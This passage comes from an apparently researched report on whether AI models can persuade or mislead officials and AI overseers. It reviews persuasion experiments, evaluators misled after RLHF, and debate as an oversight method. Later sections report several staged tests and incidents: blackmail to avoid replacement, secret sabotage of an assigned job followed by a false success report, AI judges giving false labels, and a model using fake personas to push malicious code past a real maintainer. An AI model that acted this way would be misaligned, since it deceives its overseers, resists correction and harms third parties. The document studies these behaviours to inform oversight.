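One experiment came closer to the decisions overseers make. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, had a persuader try to get someone to choose one of three policy proposals. In one of the five scenarios, which was about AI policy, each proposal could raise or lower the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knew all the effects of each proposal, while the other player knew only some.

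The game is a small version of the minister's problem, because the persuader could win by revealing some true facts and holding others back. The other player would prefer the persuader's proposal if they learned only two particular facts, but a different proposal if they learned all of them.

Moore and colleagues compared how well OpenAI's model o3 and humans could persuade another player in a game. In some games the persuader could see what the other player already knew and cared about, while in the rest the persuader had to ask or guess. The other player was at first a simple computer program that responded only to the facts and never volunteered information, then people playing a role, and finally people acting on their own values.

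| Other player | Persuader sees what they know and want: o3 / humans | Persuader has to find out: o3 / humans |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 65% / 22% | 6% / 29% |
| People playing a role | 66% / 35% | 51% / 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% / 54% | 43% / 37% |

Against the program, o3 failed when it had to find out what the program knew. It asked fewer questions than the humans did and revealed about twice as many facts, including ones that counted against its own proposal. The same habit worked much better with real people, who were more cooperative and could respond to arguments that the program ignored. An AI apparently doesn't need a detailed understanding of someone's mind to persuade them, so a model that fails tests of such understanding could still persuade people effectively.

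The 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games. The researchers excluded more than half of the games with real people because the person's first choice didn't match the values they had given in a survey or received as part of their role. When the researchers relaxed this rule, it was no longer clear that o3 benefited from seeing people's knowledge and values in the last experiment. The instructions also told people to listen to the other player, which probably made them easier to persuade. The researchers didn't publish a separate success rate for AI policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are especially easy or hard to persuade on that subject.

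Seeing what someone knows and wants may help an AI persuade them, even though information about the person added less than half a point in the *Levers* study. That study gave models details such as age, party and initial opinion, while Moore and colleagues gave o3 a list of exactly which relevant facts the other player lacked. An assistant that reads a minister's papers would have something close to that list, whereas a campaign that buys data about voters would not.

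### Why the effects are hard to find outside studies

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the experimental results but argues that they don't carry over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to these models, so if AI persuaded people as well in practice as it does in experiments, its influence should be visible by now. Tadepalli sees no evidence of such persuasion on a large scale. Simon also accepts that the ability is real but expects it to be harder to turn into real influence.

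*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for Forethought, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion, that AI beats professionals in experiments but probably not in the real world. It also argues that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. This is partly because Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, directing attention and changing what a whole group takes for granted, very little of which is tested by a 14-minute chat between strangers. Such a chat could overstate AI's influence by guaranteeing it an audience, or understate it by giving it no time to earn trust.

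The biggest difference from everyday life is probably that these studies guarantee an audience by paying participants to have the conversation. Most people don't want to debate politics with a chatbot. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal *Science*, cites a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to. If each of those 73 moved by 13 points, the average opinion of all 8,000 would move by about a tenth of a point. But people do tend to continue once they have started. Participants in the *Levers* study could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but stayed for seven on average.

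Joshua Kalla, one of the three researchers who compared AI with campaign advertisements, later tested persuasion in longer, more natural use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Other people used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The hidden persuasion moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point over the eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

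This is the best evidence against the idea that an assistant can slowly change its user's mind without the user noticing, as happens to both the minister and Rushing's politician. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

The result is less reassuring about political leaders. The chatbot could argue only when its user raised the policy, and most people seldom have reason to discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A minister who uses an assistant to prepare for meetings raises policy questions all day. Her assistant also selects the papers she reads, whereas Kalla's participants could get their news elsewhere. Eight weeks of occasional argument is a poor test of that kind of control, though it suggests that occasional argument alone wouldn't be enough to persuade her.

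*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations have begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. The reports show that people are trying this but don't establish that it works. Chen and colleagues are more worried about the future. They expect people to rely increasingly on AI agents for political information, which would give anyone who took control of those agents an existing audience.

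Tadepalli's argument also depends on influence being visible. If AI moved one voter in a hundred in a close election, pollsters and political scientists might detect it, because they can compare large groups. They can't make that comparison for a single minister who dismisses her aide after a month of slanted briefings from an AI. Her colleagues, and probably the minister herself, would see an ordinary staffing decision.

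## Experiments on officials and on people who check AI work

The people who talked to an AI about petitions or tuition fees usually knew little about the subject and didn't have to justify changing their minds to anyone. Officials and overseers often know more, may want a particular answer, work to deadlines and have to defend their decisions. Some of these differences should make them harder to persuade than the public, and others easier. Researchers have tested how politicians respond to AI-written letters and to research findings, and how well students, freelancers and survey participants check an AI's work. None of these experiments had a senior decision-maker talk to an AI, so they are only indirect evidence about ministers.

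### AI-written letters to legislators

In Rushing's story, some of the emails the politician receives are from constituents who don't exist. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether real legislators would take such emails seriously, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner used these letters to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators.

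*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 15.4 per cent of the AI-written emails and 17.3 per cent of the human-written ones. The response rates were almost the same on gun control and health policy. AI-written emails got fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but only by about 4 percentage points.

A reply suggests that the legislator's office thought the letter might be real. A member of staff may have written the reply, and it doesn't show that the legislator changed her mind, let alone her vote. The experiment is therefore evidence that an AI can reach officials, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI can persuade them.

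Some legislators spotted the fakes. One noticed an email in which "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Others looked for local details, or represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name showed the letter was fake. Current models would rarely mismatch a name and gender, and members of a national parliament can't recognise everyone they represent.

Kreps and Kriner compare this with a campaign in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules. Only 6 per cent of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 per cent, so the manipulation was easy to detect. A language model can word every letter differently, so Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings. That would protect legislators from forged letters but also make genuine letters count for less.

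### Politicians and unwelcome evidence

In 2014, political scientists showed Danish city councillors a table of satisfaction figures for two schools or two road-maintenance suppliers and asked which had done better. Each question had one right answer, but councillors had to work out the percentages to find it. For the schools, satisfaction was 84 per cent at one and 75 per cent at the other. When the table labelled the organisations A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics.

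The results changed when the table labelled one organisation public and the other private. Councillors answered correctly 84 to 98 per cent of the time if the figures fitted their views on private provision of public services, but only 38 to 61 per cent if the figures strongly contradicted those views. Danish citizens showed a similar bias about schools.

Giving councillors more evidence didn't reduce the bias. Some saw one set of results and others saw five, all pointing the same way. With five sets, councillors who liked the answer got it right more often, while those who disliked it hardly improved. When the private provider did better, the gap between councillors who liked the answer and those who disliked it grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. The gap also seemed to grow when the public provider did better, but that increase could have been chance.

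An AI that persuades mainly by supplying facts may therefore have less success with a politician who has already taken a side. This defence is only partial, because the Danish public was biased too, and AI has changed many people's opinions in conversation in other countries. Someone who misreads a table because they dislike its results might still be persuaded in a discussion. The same bias makes a politician easier to mislead with a false claim they want to believe. The minister, for example, had a reason to believe the worst of her aide because he opposed her plan.

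Brazilian mayors were more open to evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate the effect of a programme for young children, and then showed some of them the result of a randomized trial. On average, these officials moved their estimates towards the result, and moved them further if the trial was large. They showed little sign of favouring results that confirmed what they already thought, although about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

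A second experiment, covering 1,818 municipalities, measured what mayors did. The researchers invited the mayors of 881 randomly chosen municipalities to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and 38 per cent of them attended. Fifteen to 24 months later, the talk had raised the use of such letters by 10 percentage points among municipalities whose mayors attended. In the comparison group, 32 per cent of municipalities used them. Averaged over all the invited mayors, the increase was about 4 points.

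This result lasted much longer than most from experiments on the public, where changes of opinion largely faded within months. A policy can outlast the argument for it because the policy continues until someone cancels it.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. That would be more worrying, because it would mean that mayors relied more on their trust in the organisers, a national association of municipalities and well-known universities, than on the evidence. An AI assistant that had earned similar trust could then get a policy adopted without good arguments.

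The results in the two countries may have differed because of the topics. Danish parties had argued about private provision for more than twenty years, whereas the Brazilian mayors heard about a cheap and uncontroversial way to collect taxes. Officials are probably easiest to influence on technical questions where they haven't taken a public position. The design of an air-defence alert system could be such a question if the minister hasn't yet announced her plan.

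Some research on AI advice to legislators tests the advice itself. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares the reasoning of commercial models with the official explanations that accompany Romanian bills. It warns that mistakes can build up when the politician, the model and whoever evaluates the model all have limited abilities. This comparison can't show whether a legislator would notice those mistakes or follow the advice anyway.

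### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

Many developers train models on human approval. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. A model can raise its score by being right more often or by seeming right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which happened.

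The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of a model they were judging.

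| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: predicted ratings of similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions: predicted ratings from general chatbot users | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The models had barely become more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. In the first row, each question had two possible answers, and the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

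Before the training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it was wrong. Afterwards it made consistent arguments for its answer and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed those tests. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Their behavior still counts as deception under the definition El-Sayed and colleagues borrow, which doesn't require intent.

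The programming result is partly a consequence of the design. Wen and colleagues had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which naturally made it better at passing simple tests. But the reward matched human judgments almost as closely as the evaluators' judgments matched one another, so it was a fair imitation of how these people checked programs. The question-answering results don't have this problem, because that training used predicted human ratings. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less.

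Most overseers have more than three minutes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants had about seven minutes per question and could query an early ChatGPT model freely. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

People's answers were right 55 per cent of the time before they talked to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. The model's own first answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better to accept them all without checking. Some people caught the model's mistakes, often by getting it to contradict itself, but they also rejected some correct answers.

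Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this improvement in an exploratory analysis, so it needs further testing. Overall accuracy counts accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one as equally serious. For an overseer who fears a bad release more than an unnecessary delay, catching more errors could be worth some lost accuracy.

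In their second study, people checked long answers from GPT-4, a later model, by searching online. Afterward they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. A safety team that investigates a model's explanation and finds no evidence against it could likewise become more confident in an explanation that is wrong.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that a person could check a more capable AI by having two AIs debate, each arguing for a different answer, and then deciding which answer is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which is closer to the minister's assistant. The adviser argues for an assigned answer, and the assigned answer is correct about half the time.

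Early tests of debate had mixed results, according to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AIs debate about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

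According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan's team found the opposite in the same work when there was only one adviser. Judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser, and their accuracy fell. Greater persuasive skill can therefore help the judge when an equally skilled opponent is there to answer, but harm the judge when there isn't one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. The participants were 34 people who accepted mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. They judged whether specific claims were true, with help from either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for an assigned side. The models could cite reference sources, and participants could question them over three rounds.

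Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject.

| Experiment and form of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
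| Rahman and colleagues: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The averages for the single adviser combine large shifts in both directions. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 75 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for it. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one gave it up 51 per cent of the time.

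Debate protected correct beliefs better than a single adviser did, especially among people with mainstream views. These people changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of debates and 23 per cent of sessions with a single adviser.

These gains are useful but modest. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who read a debate were still wrong 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also started with a lower score than the single-adviser group, so they had more room to improve. The researchers wrote the competing statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

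Both experiments also guaranteed that one AI would argue for the truth. A safety team wouldn't have that guarantee if it asked two copies of a misaligned model to debate whether the model was safe, because the copy assigned to argue that the model was dangerous might deliberately argue badly. Debate only works if at least one of the AIs has a reason to expose the other, and Davidson and Finnveden disagree about whether misaligned AIs would expose one another.

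The voting results support having overseers judge independently. Group votes were more accurate than any other method that Carro and colleagues tried with people. Discussion after the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63 per cent before people talked to each other and 62 per cent afterwards. A company could ask each member of a safety team to write down a decision before the team meets.

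Results were less consistent when AI judges replaced the human ones. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small openly available model, from 72 to 48 per cent. In another test, the researchers gave panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing initial beliefs and required each panel to agree on an answer, which lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. But discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with a mixture of models and personas from 58 to 64 per cent. A company that wants AI reviewers to check a release should therefore not count several copies of one model as several opinions.

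Debate might also reduce the problem that Wen and colleagues found. According to Carro and colleagues, Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. In other recent work, debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

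### Expertise, motive, time and accountability

An expert should be harder to mislead, but mainly on points that the expert knows and the AI doesn't. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested that these people may have done better because they answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right.

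That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know. A safety researcher may still have private knowledge, such as how a colleague ran a test or whether a log is complete. A minister's expertise is usually in politics, which may help her judge an aide's motives but not whether an air-defence system is reliable.

People who want the right answer can still be misled. Wen and colleagues paid people twice as much for a correct judgment about a passage as for a wrong one, and the trained model still misled them. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no clear difference. This was a weak test of motivation, because the bonus depended on whether another model could improve by imitating the participant's questions. None of these evaluators had a reason to prefer one answer over the other. A safety team whose company is losing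 customers to a rival has a reason to prefer a reassuring result, and may read one the way the Danish councillors read a table whose result they welcomed.

Time pressure probably makes errors more likely, but neither of these experiments on evaluators compared short time limits with long ones. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs than the original model's, and wrote more varied tests, but still made more mistakes. The extra effort didn't help because the faulty programs could pass the kind of tests they wrote. An overseer with a month to decide could try a different kind of check, such as having an outside team design the tests.

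Accountability can make politicians more biased. In another experiment, 889 Danish councillors judged which of two elderly-care providers had the higher satisfaction rate. Some also had to write a justification they could use with someone who disagreed. The figures below are estimates for councillors whose views most strongly conflicted or agreed with the correct answer.

| Group | Correct when the answer was unwelcome | Correct when it was welcome |
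|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% |
| Citizens, no justification | 32% | 83% |
| Citizens, justification required | 47% | 81% |

Having to justify an answer clearly made councillors more biased, while weak evidence suggests it made citizens less biased. The increase in bias came from councillors who had been in office for at least five years, and didn't appear among those elected the year before. Experienced councillors tended to cite the figures when the figures suited them, and otherwise turned more often to other considerations, such as local conditions or fairness.

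This is likely because voters and rivals punish politicians for changing their minds, so experienced politicians learn to use a justification to defend a position instead of reconsidering it. The exercise used invented figures and had no consequences, and a councillor would have more to lose from a real mistake about care for the elderly. Still, even an honest aide may find it hard to turn a minister against a plan she has defended in parliament. A safety team that has already told executives a model is ready for release could be similarly hard to convince that it isn't.

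## Tests and incidents in which AI models pressed the people in charge

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model what to argue for, so the results don't show whether it would try to influence a minister or a safety team at all. Some researchers have tested this by asking models to argue for harmful things, and others by staging a conflict between a model and its overseers. Outside of tests, AI agents in 2026 pressured software developers who blocked what they were trying to do.

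### Harmful persuasion on request

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models try to persuade when told to. The researchers told one model to persuade a user of a claim, had a second model play the user, and had a third judge whether the messages contained an attempt at persuasion. The 600 claims ranged from plain facts and harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. Because no people took part, the researchers could include terrorism and kidnapping, topics on which persuading real people would be unethical.

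One of the six categories, undermining control, resembles an overseer's situation. It covers ways to get around rules and safety protocols, and includes the claim that the user should give the AI "root access", meaning full control of a computer system.

On the clearly harmful claims, GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. Claude Opus 4, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30 per cent of cases. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o on harmful examples, it almost never refused.

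Six months later, the researchers tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly stopped trying to persuade on the clearly harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90 per cent of the time when set to reason briefly before answering, and about 25 per cent when set to reason more. The researchers had told the models that this was research and that they should persuade as if their lives depended on it, which might have excused or provoked the attempts. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75 per cent of the time. The rates for Google's models rose and fell sharply from one release to the next, so this result is a poor guide to how later Google models will behave.

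GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of the time to argue for conspiracy theories or claims about undermining human control, up from about zero in the earlier models. Developers can evidently train a model to refuse almost every request of a given type, since two companies did so for crimes. Requests about access are harder to sort, because an engineer who wants help persuading the IT department to give a program more permissions usually has an honest reason.

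The test used blunt requests, but in ordinary office work a harmful purpose may emerge only gradually. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which this happened. In one, GPT-5.5 worked for the founder of a company that was closing down. When an investor asked why the final payout was so low, the model drafted a friendly reply about closing costs that left out $35,000 the founder had paid himself. It later refused to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. Both models served a person with an agenda, as an assistant directed by a minister's rival would.

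### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, studied when models start persuading people without being told to. They tried two ways of giving models certain personality traits. Further training on examples of the traits made models more likely to persuade people unprompted, but adjusting a model's internal activity while it was running didn't reliably have that effect.

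Training a model to persuade people about harmless subjects also made it more likely to argue for controversial and harmful claims. A company that trained an assistant to sell holidays could therefore find that it pushes users on other matters too. This could happen without a hostile developer or a hidden goal, though volunteering opinions is still very different from pursuing a plan against the model's overseers.

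### Pleas and blackmail in staged tests

Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, describes a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails saying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic had instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

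To elicit blackmail, Anthropic had to design a scenario in which the model's only other option was to accept being replaced. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred them to blackmail, and it emailed pleas to the people who would decide whether to replace it. Such pleas are open persuasion, and an overseer can weigh them like any other argument, whereas blackmail is closer to coercion.

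A wider Anthropic study in June 2025 put 16 models from several companies in a similar position. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, so the behaviour was not specific to one company's training.

These scenarios were contrived. Real inboxes seldom contain a ruinous secret about the person who is about to shut down the model reading them, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might treat the set-up as the start of a story about a machine that turns on its makers. The June study has some evidence against that explanation. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. But what a model writes about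 its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

The high percentages come from a scenario that the researchers built to produce blackmail, so they don't measure how likely an assistant in a real office is to do the same. They do show that a model can threaten an overseer without being told to. The engineer and the executive were invented, so the tests can't show whether a real engineer or executive would have given in.

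According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. A good result on a famous test is less reassuring than on a new one, because developers know what to train against and newer models may recognise the scenario. Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for failures that nobody had yet tried to fix.

### Newer models that misled their overseers

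In one new scenario, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company, on a project to remove other models' ability to reflect on themselves. In the scenario's backstory, the agent had objected twice, and the project leader, Maya, had then told it that the decision was final and stopped it from posting in the discussion channel.

In the run that the researchers describe most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would restart it. So it secretly changed the job to have no effect and reported that everything had gone well. When Maya asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether anything was missing from the summary, the model admitted what it had done. Her questions could have come from a standard form, and they worked even though she suspected nothing. They might not have worked on a model that was willing to lie outright.

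Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, though many of them openly blocked or changed the work without permission. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also included a remark that the situation might be a test, a much higher rate than for most of the other models. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that alone may explain why it compares badly with the rest.

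Claude models did worse in a test of AI judges, the models many companies use to grade other models' behaviour. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 conversations in which a model had refused to follow its operator's instructions because the work would either distress AI systems or help with mass surveillance. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed the instructions, and the right answer was always no.

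The labels depended on how the judge believed they would affect future models. When a truthful label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave a false label 86 per cent of the time. When a false label would have that effect, it gave one 17 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74 and 3 per cent. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the model had plainly refused, and then labelled it as having complied.

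Under the first rule, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1 per cent. These rates can't be fairly compared with those of Claude models, because the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 7 per cent under a stricter definition of following instructions, mostly because the model then declined to give a usable answer. Even when the judges could formally decline, several Claude models gave false labels in 4 to 27 per cent of cases.

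A safety team that relies on AI judges to score thousands of conversations will base its decision on the scores, so false scores can mislead it as badly as the one-sided briefings misled the minister, even though nobody in this test received a persuasive message. Many people would share the judges' apparent motive, which was to protect refusals to help with surveillance. That makes the result more awkward for developers, because training a model to have good values doesn't guarantee that it will report truthfully to people who might act against those values.

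### A software maintainer under pressure from Mythos 5

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether seven models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To measure their full ability, it had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

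In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes it complaining to a maintainer, "I don’t think your warning is fair".

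The maintainer refused the change despite the pressure, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm but thought that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, because avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The institute itself was slower to notice the unauthorised activity, which began on 25 July, because nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, a general security alarm detected data leaving one of the test machines through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The incident report does not describe the model telling its overseers anything false.

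A fault in the test contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. In some runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution, which made the task nearly impossible within the rules. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the fault can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, or told it not to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs and, according to Constantin, calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

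### What the model took the maintainer to be

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character who was part of the exercise. This was an understandable mistake if the model had good grounds for it, but otherwise the explanation is more worrying. In August, UK AISI couldn't tell how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduced a fuller inquiry, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

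The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. Each replay began just before the attack, from a summary of the model's work up to that point. To this summary they added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

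When the researchers added about four statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. When they added all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Constantin's article opens by saying that the model kept attacking after learning that its targets were real, but that happened in these replays, not in the original incident.

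Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently continued attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people. The result partly depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear mismatch between words and behaviour. An overseer who interviews a model about what it would do should still be cautious, because good answers are poor evidence of what it does during a long and difficult task.

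Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. It cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also have such files. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although that was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such arguments, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks even when they relied on false beliefs to do so. They could not confirm this because they had no access to the details of that training.

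The same habit can mislead people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning. In a separate Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 attacked real targets. Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning presented it as acceptable. The reasoning investigators see may also be incomplete. The Record reports that Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and that at one point the smaller model appeared to stop and refuse to help with plans involving deception.

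To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, in the other runs, examined why it stopped.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
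| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it expected an attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. The later Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

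UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, but that in 89 per cent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The results were in fact fabricated, so the model may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously anyway, because Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated.

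Mythos 5 had a task, and the maintainer's approval was one way to complete it. Nothing in these investigations suggests that it was trying to gain freedom or avoid being shut down. An AI could therefore pressure an overseer without any lasting ambition of its own, if the overseer's approval were all it still needed to finish a task.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

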